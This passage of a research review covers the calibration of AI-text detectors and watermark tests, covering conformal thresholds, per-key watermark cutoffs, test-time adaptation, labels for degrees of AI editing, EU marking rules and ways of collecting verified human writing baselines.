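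Suppose there are 99 calibration texts and the target is 1%. If a new text is human and exchangeable with them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest of the 100. If it does score highest, p is 1/100 and the detector flags it. If any calibration text scores at least as high, p is at least 2/100 and the new text passes. With only 98 calibration texts, the smallest possible p would be 1/99, slightly over 1%, so the detector could never flag anything. Mandap and colleagues calculate that a 0.1% target needs at least 999 texts, and the same formula gives 9,999 for a 0.01% target.

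These minimums are uncomfortably small, because the guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With 99 texts, the threshold is the highest score among them, and the false positive rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated this variation for a 1% target. The middle 95% of false positive rates ran from 0.02% to 3.71% with 100 calibration texts, and from 0.64% to 1.37% with 2,000.

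The guarantee also covers only one test of each text. If an editor runs three detectors, each with a 1% target, and acts on any flag, the detectors could together wrongly flag up to 3% of human texts. Mandap and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the tests in advance. Twelve equally weighted tests with a combined target of 1% would need at least 1,199 calibration texts.

Baseline drift breaks exchangeability. If the calibration texts date from 2019 and people now write more like AI, a new human text is more likely than an old one to rank near the top of the detector's scores. The false positive rate can then exceed the target by as much as the total variation distance between old and new human work. Recent calibration texts solve this if they represent the people whose work the detector will check.

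Even then, the false positive rate can be correct overall but differ widely between groups of people. In the earlier bell-curve example, 80% of people write as before, and the scores of the other 20%, who edit with AI, rise by 2. Raising the threshold to about 3.65 brings the overall false positive rate back to 1%, but the rate is about 5% for people who edit with AI and 0.01% for everyone else. The detection rate also falls from 75% to 26%.

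### Separate thresholds for short and long texts

Zhu, Ren and colleagues tested conformal calibration on existing text detectors in *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (May 2025). They found that longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold strict enough for long human texts let many short AI texts through. Their method, multiscaled conformal prediction, groups the calibration texts by length and sets a separate threshold for each range.

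Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 human calibration texts from each of four collections and tested the detectors on another 2,500 human texts and 2,500 AI texts from the same collection. The false positive rates stayed within the targets, which ranged from 0.5% to 20%. The separate thresholds also improved detection. At a 0.5% target, Binoculars caught 73% of the AI texts in the MAGE collection, compared with 24% using a single conformal threshold. In RealDet, a collection they built, the rate rose from 74% to 84%. The gains over the detector's original set-up were smaller in the other two collections, at about seven and two percentage points.

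This is good evidence that the method works when the calibration and test texts are exchangeable, but randomly sampling both from one collection ensures that they are. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars only on news, scientific abstracts or social media and tested it on other collections, its false positive rates were higher. Calibrating on a mixture of many kinds of writing generally worked better.

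In November 2026, Janga and Zhan tested how a threshold set on long texts performs on short ones. They cut human texts from Wikipedia, news and product reviews to between 10 and 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the 10-token human texts.

Most of this error follows from averaging. If a detector's score is an average over the tokens, it varies more when there are fewer tokens to average. For a threshold set at length n₀ and used at length n, Janga and Zhan derive

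new false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is 1.645 for a 5% target. Going from 200 tokens to 10 multiplies z by 0.22 and gives a predicted rate of 36%, somewhat above the 29.4% they measured. The scores of Binoculars don't quite follow a bell curve.

The formula also assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars but not of a simpler detector that measures only how predictable a text is. Short human texts looked much less predictable, probably because a language model has little context for the first few words. As texts got shorter, the simpler detector's false positive rate therefore fell, while that of Binoculars rose. At 10 tokens the simpler detector's rate was 1.0%, well below the 5% target, but the threshold was too strict to catch much AI text.

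Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate over 300 random divisions of the data to between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three detectors at all six lengths. A single threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens was too coarse, because Binoculars then flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

Short texts remained hard to classify even with correct thresholds. At the 5% target, Binoculars caught 10.5% of AI texts at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector decline to judge texts of any length at which its detection rate is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, it would have declined at every length they tested.

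Calibrating by length also left large differences in false positive rates between kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, the predictability detector flagged 4.9% of human texts overall, but 13.2% of Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of news texts. A separate threshold for each kind of writing would fix this, but each threshold would need its own calibration texts.

### A trial on email

The method can also reduce detection much more than expected if a detector gives many texts the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on phishing and spam filters. The filters were a trained classifier based on the language model BERT and two general AI models that estimated the chance that an email was phishing. They calibrated each filter on 2,000 legitimate emails and compared the resulting thresholds with ordinary ones chosen on other labelled emails. The table shows the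 results for a 1% target.

| Filter | Legitimate emails flagged, ordinary threshold | Legitimate emails flagged, conformal | Unwanted emails caught, ordinary threshold | Unwanted emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude returned only 11 different scores and GPT-4o 10, while BERT returned 1,176. When many emails share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. For GPT-4o, the conformal threshold had to let through a large group of emails with the same score, including about a third of the unwanted emails. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised the share of unwanted emails caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged. General models used as AI detectors could have the same problem if they answer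 in round numbers.

Bista and colleagues also calibrated on legitimate emails from one archive and tested on those from another. GPT-4o's false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when the calibration emails came from the SpamAssassin archive instead. BERT's rate on SpamAssassin emails rose from 1.1% to 2.1% when the calibration emails came from Enron, but this was only about eight more of the 801 emails. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions. Calibrating on a different source can therefore break the guarantee, but it doesn't always cause a practical problem.

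Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating on fresh legitimate examples whenever the model or prompt changes. They warn that confirmed legitimate emails aren't a random sample, because some are confirmed only because the filter let them through. A similar problem would arise if a developer recalibrated an AI detector on texts that it had recently passed. Suppose drift has raised its false positive rate from 1% to 9.2%. The texts it passed all score below the old threshold, so a new threshold that flags 1% of them must be lower. The detector would then flag about 10.1% of human texts, and each repeat of the procedure would raise that rate further.

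### Watermark thresholds on new sources and later years

Some watermark tests need a human baseline in practice, although they aren't supposed to. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined seven tests for text and three for images. These included SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, and the researchers' own reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain.

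Each test used 1,000 random keys and measured how often each key flagged content without the watermark. The target rate was 1%, and a key counted as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of that content. Most collections contained 10,000 items, so a good key would rarely exceed 1.5% by chance.

Most watermark tests have a mathematical guarantee on the false positive rate averaged over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average rate would be 1%, but a company with one of the worse keys would have a rate of 10%.

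Some watermark keys flag human text more often than others because human texts share common phrases. In a scheme called KGW, the key and the preceding token determine which next tokens are "green". The AI model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would, and the test counts them. If a key happens to make common nouns green after "the", nearly every English text will contain extra green tokens. With the theoretical threshold, about 10% of KGW's keys were bad on ordinary web text.

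Conformal calibration can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each key. When Dao and colleagues calibrated every key on 10,000 passages from the web collection C4 and tested it on other C4 passages, almost no key was bad. The next table shows the results of using the same thresholds on Python code.

| Watermark test | Bad keys on code, theoretical threshold | Bad keys on code, calibrated on web text | Average false positive rate on code, calibrated on web text |
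|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 7.5% | 23.8% | 1.1% |
| TextSeal | 10.9% | 25.3% | 1.2% |
| Gumbel-max | 11.0% | 23.8% | 1.2% |
| GaussMark | 2.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| textGrain (reconstruction) | 4.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| SynthID, simple score | 3.8% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| SynthID, learned score | no theoretical threshold | 100% | 34.1% |

For KGW, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, calibration on the wrong source more than doubled the number of bad keys, because it corrected each key's bias on web text and the bias on code was different. The average false positive rates of these three watermarks still stayed close to 1%, so most of the failures were moderate.

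SynthID's learned score failed much more seriously. This version of the test combines the evidence with a trained model and has no theoretical threshold to fall back on. It flagged a third of the code on average, as well as 10.7% of Enron emails, 20.4% of European Parliament proceedings and 20.8% of legal documents, but only 0.4% of Wikipedia articles. Dao and colleagues suspect that companies use a version of the learned score but can't confirm it, and a company could have calibrated its own test on a wider range of text.

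Images gave a similar result. After calibration on everyday photographs, the share of bad keys for the Tree-Ring watermark rose from 4.3% to 40.1% on chest X-rays, where its average false positive rate was 1.5%. Ordinary image detectors can be even more sensitive to the data used to set a threshold. UnivFD flagged 0.2% of a set of phone photographs when its threshold was set on one collection, and 39.1% of the same photographs when it was set on another.

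Dao and colleagues then tested the effect of time by calibrating each key on one year of material and testing it on later years from the same source. They used web pages from FineWeb and photographs from Wikimedia Commons, both from 2013 to 2025. For KGW, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the gap between calibration and test, and GaussMark showed a weaker trend. SynthID's learned score deteriorated fastest, while SynthID's simple score and textGrain hardly changed. Among the image watermarks, Stable Signature also got worse with time, but Tree-Ring and VideoSeal hardly changed.

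This experiment avoids the usual difficulty of finding recent text that is certainly human. Dao and colleagues had only just drawn the keys, so no page from 2025 could carry their watermarks, whether a person or an AI model had written it, and every flag was an error. The result can't isolate changes in human writing, because AI text and new subjects both became more common on the web. It does show that a threshold can become outdated as the source of the text changes. A growing share of keys above 1.5% doesn't show how far above it they were.

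Using more preceding tokens may reduce the problem. KGW, TextSeal and Gumbel-max use only one, so a few common words affect a large part of every text. SynthID's simple score and textGrain, which stayed stable, use four, and any particular run of four tokens is rare. When Dao and colleagues changed a simplified KGW from one token to four, the share of bad keys on web text fell from 11.8% to zero. On code, which repeats long phrases such as licence notices, 1.6% of keys were still bad. Using more tokens also makes a watermark easier to remove by editing.

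### A cutoff that works for nearly every key

Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter cutoff that needs no calibration texts. If the target false positive rate is α, the test flags a text only when its theoretical p-value is at most α²/4. For a 1% target, the cutoff is 0.0025%, or 1/400 of the target.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which says that if a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it exceeds b is at most its average divided by b. Here the quantity is a key's false positive rate. At a cutoff of t, the average rate over all keys is at most t, so

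share of keys with a false positive rate above b ≤ t / b

Setting t to α²/4 and b to α/2 makes the right-hand side α/2. For a 1% target, this means at most 0.5% of keys can have a false positive rate above 0.5%. If more did, they alone would push the average above 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%, the value of t. The chance of drawing one of these keys is therefore at most 0.5%, and any other key wrongly flags a text at most 0.5% of the time, so the total chance of a wrong flag is at most 1%.

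A change in human writing can't invalidate this argument as long as the theoretical p-value is valid for every possible text. The p-value is exactly valid for GaussMark, Stable Signature and VideoSeal, but only approximately valid for the other text watermarks, because it treats different parts of a text as independent. In the trial, the cutoff eliminated bad keys in every collection for every test with a theoretical p-value. Dao and colleagues also prove that no looser cutoff would give the same guarantee for every possible watermark, though a looser one might be enough for a particular watermark.

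Detection rates fell only slightly for long texts. On AI texts of 1,000 tokens, the rate stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 99.8% to 99.3% for KGW, from 98.6% to 95.3% for Gumbel-max, and from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark. Part of the difference between these watermarks came from the AI models that wrote the texts. Detection rates for the image watermarks barely fell. The drop is larger for shorter passages because they contain less evidence of the watermark.

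This proof doesn't apply to ordinary detectors because they have no secret key. It uses Markov's inequality on an average over random keys, each chosen independently of the text. Pangram's score for an essay involves no such random draw, so its false positive rate depends entirely on what human essays look like. A developer can still flag fewer people by choosing a stricter threshold, but nothing guarantees that the resulting rate will hold if human writing changes.

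Applying the strict cutoff to a conformal p-value, as a developer might try with SynthID's learned score, does not help either. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.0025% would take about 40,000 calibration texts. More importantly, the p-value would still be valid only if those texts were exchangeable with new human work. Dao and colleagues advise against conformal watermark tests where a false accusation would do serious harm. The same concern applies to an ordinary detector, which has no theoretical p-value to use instead.

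### How test-time adaptation works

A new threshold doesn't improve the evidence a detector uses. Test-time adaptation is meant to improve it by training the detector on new, unlabelled texts. Ren and colleagues mainly use a method called (TED)ⁿ, which needs labelled examples of only one class. When human writing has drifted, that class is AI text.

The method alternates between two tasks, estimating the AI share of the unlabelled batch and training a classifier:

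1. It trains a classifier to distinguish the labelled AI texts from the batch, which contains both human and AI texts.
2. It scores AI texts and unlabelled texts that it kept out of training. Suppose 60% of the AI texts score above 0.9, and 24% of the unlabelled ones do. If no human text scores that high, the AI share of the batch is 24/60, or 40%.
3. It sets aside the highest-scoring 40% of the batch as probable AI text, treats the rest as human, and trains the classifier again.
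4. It repeats the estimate and the training with the improved classifier.

The classifier therefore learns what human writing looks like by using the current batch, without any old human text. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so the computing required isn't a serious obstacle.

AI text is the labelled class here because developers can easily produce more of it. If they labelled old human text instead, the method would learn to treat anything unlike it as AI, including human writing that reflects new habits. Ren and colleagues use human text as the labelled class when human writing is stable and a new AI model has appeared.

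The choice of labelled class therefore determines which error is more likely. If the labelled examples are AI text, the detector tends to classify unfamiliar material in the batch as human. That protects people whose writing has changed, but it could let through text from an AI model that the examples don't include. Using labelled human text instead tends to make the detector classify unfamiliar material as AI. Ren and colleagues didn't test the situation developers now face, in which human and AI writing change at the same time.

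Ren and colleagues expect a combination of labelled AI text and old human labels to work best in practice, although in their backtest this combination brought back some of the drift. How well it worked would depend on how much weight the old labels received.

### What adaptation needs and where it fell short

The method requires a classifier that can separate human and AI text. If their scores overlap, the highest-scoring texts will include human ones. Suppose 1% of human texts also score above 0.9 in the example. In a batch that is half AI, the estimated share would be 50.8%, a trivial error. In a batch that is only 5% AI, the estimate would be 6.6%, about a third too high. The backtest used batches that were half AI, so it may make the method look more reliable than it would be for an editor who receives mostly human work.

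AI-assisted writing is likely to cause this kind of overlap, and Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments. They expect the method to extend to a third class, but someone would first have to define that class.

The batch must also be large enough to learn from. In the backtest, the method trained on 2,500 labelled AI abstracts and the sentences of 2,500 unlabelled ones, and used a third as many again to estimate the AI share. A conference with tens of thousands of reviews could supply a batch of that size, but a teacher with 30 essays could not. Because the detector learns from the batch it is checking, its verdict on one essay could also depend on the others in the batch.

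Finally, the labelled AI texts must resemble the AI texts in the batch. This was easy in the backtest because the same four models produced both sets, using the same prompt and abstracts from the same year. Real users choose among many models and write their own prompts. A developer who wanted AI versions of recent abstracts would also have to start from abstracts that might already contain AI writing.

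Even under these conditions, the adapted detector caught less AI text than the fixed one and still flagged about one in ten human sentences. Ren and colleagues think detectors may need labelled human writing to perform well overall, and they don't know whether adaptation would keep working through many years of change.

It fell much further short when the genre changed. Ren and colleagues tested this on the RAID benchmark by moving detectors from one genre to another, this time with human text as the labelled class. The next table shows the share of human texts that passed.

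| Change of genre | Human texts passed, fixed detector | Human texts passed, adapted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Books to abstracts | 24% | 67% |
| News to recipes | 10% | 65% |
| Reddit posts to reviews | 12% | 66% |
| Abstracts to news | 13% | 14% |
| Reviews to Reddit posts | 11% | 13% |

Adaptation helped greatly in three cases but hardly at all in the other two, and even at its best the adapted classifier wrongly flagged a third of human texts. The make-up of the unlabelled batch may explain much of this. It combined human texts from the old genre with AI texts from the new one, so a classifier could learn to treat the new genre as a sign of AI. If so, the problem lies more in the batch than in the algorithm, because the batch contained no human texts from the new genre, which the classifier would later have to judge.

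### What each remedy must know about today's human work

The remedies differ most in how much recent human work they need and whether anyone has to verify that it is human.

| Remedy | Recent human work needed | Control of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Verified sample, at least 99 texts for a 1% target or 999 for 0.1% | Guaranteed on average, if the sample represents new work |
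| Conformal thresholds by length | The same minimum for each range of lengths | Guaranteed on average within each range, under the same condition |
| Test-time adaptation with labelled AI text | Unlabelled batch that includes current human work | No guarantee |
| Strict watermark cutoff | None | Guaranteed for nearly every key, if the theoretical p-value is valid |

The watermark cutoff requires the least knowledge of human writing, but it works only on text from models that add the watermark, and it can't show who supplied the ideas.

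Test-time adaptation relies on assumptions about the batch instead of verified human texts. This could be a good trade-off for estimating the AI share of a large collection, where a modest error may be tolerable. It is a weaker basis for accusing an individual, because nobody can check the false positive rate without some texts known to be human.

A conformal threshold needs those texts from the start, but relatively few of them. A thousand recent human texts are enough to set the threshold of a detector like Pangram for a 0.1% target, though far too few to train it, since its first version used millions. If human and AI scores have moved closer together, the detection rate will be lower. A developer could try to recover some of that loss by first adapting the detector to unlabelled texts and then setting its threshold on a separate verified sample. Ren and colleagues did not test this combination,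 because they used a fixed threshold of 0.5 throughout.

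## Finer labels and verified samples of human work

With a new threshold, a detector must still label each item human or AI, and someone must verify the human work used to set the threshold. Replacing the two labels with degrees of AI use addresses the first problem. Collecting new work under conditions that show how much AI contributed addresses the second.

### How EditLens scores an edit

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the detector behind Pangram 3.0, which scores how much AI has edited a text without seeing the original. They started with reviews, stories, news and educational web articles from before 2022. Three AI models edited these texts and also wrote entirely new counterparts. The edits followed instructions from a list of 303, such as "Make this more formal".

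The training target comes from the distance between each original and its edited version. A separate language model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the cosine distance d measures how far the two lists differ in direction. In the simplest version of EditLens, the target is

(d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. An edit with a distance of 0.06 therefore gets a target of 0.25. The detector then learns to predict this number from the edited text alone.

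Both ends of the scale are conventions. Thai and colleagues chose the lower limit by reading examples and deciding which edits, such as one added comma, left a text entirely human. They set the upper limit where it best separated heavy edits from generated text, so a thorough rewrite of a person's essay can get the same target as a fully generated one. Another measure counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. It ignores deletions, so cutting half an essay would count as no edit.

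Three people with long experience of AI writing checked the measures by choosing the heavier edit in each of 100 pairs. Agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance measure therefore roughly matches how experienced readers judge edits, though they would often disagree about which of two similar edits is heavier.

### Errors on untouched text

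EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Its two main versions were 93.8% and 94.0% accurate at determining whether AI was used on a text at all.

Those accuracies combine false flags with missed AI use, but the published results allow an estimate of each. In the same test, the accuracy and F1 score of Binoculars match those of a rule that flags everything, so about 31% of the test texts must have been untouched human writing. Given that share, the scores for EditLens imply that it flagged 6% to 8% of untouched texts and missed 5% to 6% of those that AI had edited or generated. An older Pangram detector with two labels flagged at most about 2% of the untouched texts but missed more than a quarter of the others.

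A false positive rate of 6% would be far too high for accusations, but Thai and colleagues chose these thresholds for the best F1 score, and a commercial product can use stricter ones. Pangram 3.0 flagged no untouched reviews in the peer-review test, but passed about three quarters of the polished ones. Saha and colleagues warn that the two commercial detectors they tested may have been trained on those old reviews, which would make the results for untouched text too favourable.

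### How GPTZero labels mixed and polished text

A text can combine human and AI work in two ways, which Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) call "mixed" and "polished" in *GPTZero*. In a mixed text, a person may write one paragraph and have a model write the next, so each sentence has a single author. For a polished text, a person may ask a model to rephrase the whole thing, which leaves contributions from both in every sentence.

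The detector first labels text as human, AI or mixed, then divides the AI class into pure AI, polished, and AI text that a model has paraphrased. If it can't distinguish among these, it uses the broader label "AI". Someone who only had their grammar corrected could have their writing labeled "AI" because the detector couldn't tell polishing from generation.

The mixed class also removes an ambiguity in two-label detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that half the text is AI-generated or that the detector assigns a 50% probability to all of it being AI-generated.

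To build the polished class, Adam and colleagues had models improve human texts, then discarded results that were too far from the originals or too close to them. They dropped the closest ones to reduce the risk of mistaking human writing for polished writing. In a test on 4,631 polished texts, the detector labelled 90.2% correctly, 5.3% as AI and 4.4% as human. The texts labelled human had changed less on average. If the test texts went through the same filter, as the definition of "polished" suggests, the 4.4% understates how often the detector labels the most lightly edited texts as human.

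In the peer-review test, GPTZero labelled 86% of polished reviews "mixed", which doesn't fit these definitions because a model had reworked each review as a whole. The product's labels may have changed between versions, so a school that bases a rule on one of them would need to check what it currently means.

### How MixDetect marks edited words

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, try to show which words a model changed. To create the training labels, they line up each original with its edited version:

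1. They find runs of identical words and use them as fixed points.
2. Between these points, they pair the remaining words by their meaning in context, without changing their order.
3. They give an unchanged word a score of 0 and an inserted word a score of 1. A replacement scores 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced.

Deleted words get no label, because they have no place in the edited text.

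The detector learns to predict from the finished text whether a model changed each word and, if so, how much. This distinguishes light edits to many words from heavy edits to a few. Suppose a model makes small changes, each scoring 0.2, to 40 words of one 100-word paragraph, and large changes, each scoring 0.8, to 10 words of another. Both paragraphs have an overall score of 0.08, but a teacher might well accept the first and question the second.

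In tests, a randomly chosen edited word scored higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one 88.5% of the time. That accuracy is enough to suggest where to look, but much too weak to prove that a model chose a particular word.

The average score for 86 texts was 0.011 both before and after people revised them. AI-edited versions averaged 0.594, and each scored higher than both human drafts of the same text. Lighter AI edits scored much closer to human writing. APT-Eval texts with the lightest polishing averaged 0.085, and those where a model was asked to change the smallest share of words averaged 0.040.

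Bao and colleagues also found that Grammarly's AI edits raised a text's score in 99.5% of cases, but they could compare it with the original's score, which a teacher who sees only the final essay can't do. MixDetect did about as well as a smaller version of EditLens at detecting whether AI had been used on a text at all, with average F1 scores of 0.929 and 0.921.

### One essay under two rules

Adam and colleagues give the example of a short student essay, full of spelling mistakes, about a memoir. A model told to improve the spelling and grammar mostly corrected errors, but when told to "polish" the essay, it added that the details "help paint a cozy, caring atmosphere", an interpretation the student hadn't written. Both versions count as polished in GPTZero's training data.

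If the teacher bans all AI, both versions break the rule. If the teacher permits editing, the corrected version is allowed, but the polished one is doubtful because the model supplied a small part of the analysis.

Suppose the student submits the corrected version. Under the ban, the teacher would act on any label other than "human" and would be right to flag the essay. Under the permissive rule, only the label "AI" would lead the teacher to act, and flagging the essay would be a mistake. The table shows how often the essay would be flagged under each rule if it were typical of the polished texts in three tests.

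| Detector and test | AI banned: violation caught | Editing permitted: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, company's own test | 95.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTZero, polished peer reviews | 89.5% | 3.4% |
| Pangram 3.0, polished peer reviews | 25.3% | 3.1% |

The rates for a corrected essay could be lower, because most of these texts had more than their spelling changed.

The machine-learning conference ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025, while ICLR 2026 allowed them to use it for paraphrasing and grammar. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule like ICLR's. A wrongful flag rate of 3% supports their conclusion if a flag alone leads to punishment, but it is less of an obstacle to enforcement if a flag only prompts someone to ask for drafts.

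In 2026, the NeurIPS conference used a rule based on degree for its position papers, rejecting 178 submissions (18.4%) because Pangram flagged a large share of their windows, the short passages into which it divides a paper. Saha and colleagues point out that their 3% error rate applies to a single window. If errors were independent, a polished paper with 20 windows would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of having more than half of them flagged. But an author's style could cause errors in many windows at once, and their data can't show how often that happens.

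Measuring how much a text was edited doesn't show who supplied the ideas. EditLens scores rose by 0.38 on average when AI edited human text and fell by 0.33 when human experts edited AI text, so a middling score could come from either process. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues propose four classes that separate human text polished by a model from AI text reworked to seem human, since rules often treat these differently. These classes are closer to what a teacher needs to know, but they are harder for a detector to assign from the finished text alone.

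### The editing exception in EU law

The European Union has had to make a similar distinction. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect it. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with "one narrow exception for watermarking" (Heywood, 2026).

The duty doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. The guidelines give examples of both kinds of editing.

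| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Imitating a specific person's voice |
| Removing noise or sharpening a photograph | Adding or removing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Substantially altering a face |

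The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. The guidelines also concern the companies that provide AI systems, so a teacher can still forbid AI editing that doesn't have to be marked.

The Commission classifies AI-assisted work differently from detectors. GPTZero's scheme puts a lightly polished essay in the AI class, but EU law doesn't require the essay to be marked. A translation needs no mark either, although the model chose every word. Sharpening a photograph is exempt only if it doesn't change the content. That exemption would be hard to apply to the zoomed licence plate described by Masud and colleagues, because enhancement changed the letters.

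Because of the exception, a missing mark can't prove that a person worked without AI. Even if every company complied, unmarked text would include plenty of writing that AI had lightly edited, so collecting it alone wouldn't give anyone a baseline of writing done without AI.

### Paying people to write under supervision

The strongest evidence of unaided writing comes from watching people write on a computer without AI or internet access. This shows that no model edited the text at the time, though the writer may already have picked up phrases from AI prose. A baseline of recent writing should include that influence.

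The main cost is people's time. Showing that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 independent documents, ideally each by a different writer. Paying each writer for one hour at $30, the rate Thai and colleagues paid their annotators, would cost about $90,000, excluding rooms and supervisors. Thai and colleagues estimate that their dataset of about 68,000 texts cost roughly $530 to create, because the human texts already existed and models produced the rest.

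Paying people without supervising them is cheaper but unreliable. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 30% of online workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

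Even the remaining 15% would ruin a calibration set. In the earlier bell-curve example, human scores centre on 0 and AI scores on 3. If 15% of the supposedly human texts were AI-generated, the threshold that flags 1% of the set would rise from 2.3 to about 4.5. The detector would then flag hardly any human writers, but it would catch only about 7% of AI texts instead of 75%.

It may also be hard to recruit a representative sample. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes this problem in a study of programmers by METR, an AI evaluation group. The study assigned some tasks to be done without AI, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do that way. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most. If writers behave similarly, a paid sample would include too few people who rely on AI, such as those who find English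 difficult.

Supervised writing also differs from ordinary work. People have limited time, few sources and little chance to revise, so an exam essay may be a poor guide to how a student writes a dissertation. A university could easily collect exam scripts, but it would need to test whether a threshold set on them also worked for coursework.

### Records of the writing process

A process record shows how a document was written. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a file, and Grammarly Authorship, a tool for Google Docs and Microsoft Word, records which passages the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI. A gradual history of false starts and rearranged paragraphs is good evidence that someone composed the text there, but not proof, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

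Such records cost little, but they intrude a good deal on privacy because they can preserve abandoned thoughts and show when the writer worked. The writer must also have recorded the work from the start. The sample would miss people who write by hand, dictate or use other software, as well as many who don't want to be watched. If only writers whose records showed no AI use shared them, the baseline would again lack people who use AI within the rules.

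Records of how a text was written could be more useful for labelling degrees of AI help than for verifying samples of work done without AI. EditLens and MixDetect are trained on edits that researchers requested, usually with one instruction applied once. A record of real work could include the draft before a model edited it, the suggestions the writer accepted and their later changes. Developers could then train detectors on the kind of AI help people actually use.

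### Signed photographs

For photographs, a camera can create a record when it takes the picture. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works roughly as follows:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the image data.
2. It signs the hash, along with details of how it made the picture, using a secret key stored in the device.
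3. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed record of later changes.

Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach these records to photographs taken with the built-in camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attach them to pictures that the owner makes or edits with AI tools, so those records don't help anyone collect ordinary photographs. Leica, Sony and Nikon have added signing to some professional cameras.

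A valid signature shows that a device with the right key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene may still be fake, because a camera can photograph a screen, and a phone may have invented some of the detail. The signing process can also fail, as it did in 2025, when a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a valid signature for an image the camera hadn't captured. Nikon revoked the certificates.

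Signing costs the phone's owner nothing extra, but a researcher would need the original files, since many websites remove the signed records when they process an upload. A baseline made only from Pixels would also omit the processing in most people's phones, since Apple and Samsung phones supplied about 90% of the photographs in the LAION-Mobile audit. It would still help fill a gap in that audit, which had hardly any pictures from recent phones.

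### If everyone edits with AI

One objection to finer labels is that detectors would still have to distinguish human writing from lightly edited writing. If nearly everyone comes to use light AI editing, developers will have little recent writing done without AI from which to learn the difference.

EditLens's continuous score is already exposed to the same drift as a two-label detector, because its human texts all predate 2022. Thai and colleagues show that the best possible score for a text is the average edit size among texts that look like it. Suppose that 80% of the training texts in a polished style had AI edits of size 0.5, and the other 20% had none. The right score for that style is 0.4. If more people start writing that way unaided, so that only 40% of such texts are edited, the right score falls to 0.2. A detector trained on the old texts would still give 0.4, and people who had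 used no AI would appear to have used quite a lot.

The objection is weaker where the rules permit editing, because the important boundary is then between edited and generated text, and drawing it doesn't require a class of untouched text. Detectors also draw that boundary somewhat more accurately. The best version of EditLens separated generated text from everything else with 96.4% accuracy, and MixDetect's average F1 score rose from 0.929 to 0.980. These results come from artificial edits, though, and when a model rewrites a person's whole draft, little remains for a detector to distinguish it from generated text. Huang and colleagues found that raising a two-label detector's threshold until it flagged no polished reviews caused a "catastrophic drop" in detection of generated ones, which helps explain why their public tool uses three labels and counts polished text as human.

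If an organisation banned all AI help but nearly everyone still used it for light editing, detectors would find it almost impossible to separate the few untouched texts from the many barely edited ones, because current detectors often miss the traces of such editing. Better training data might help a little, but the organisation would probably do better to change the rule or supervise the work.

Where some help is allowed, the new baseline should include work made with that help. A university that permits grammar tools could have students write with them under supervision, keep records of the writing process, and use the finished essays to set its detector's threshold. The sample would have to include enough students who rely heavily on the tools to measure the false positive rate for that group separately, and the university would need to repeat this when the tools changed.
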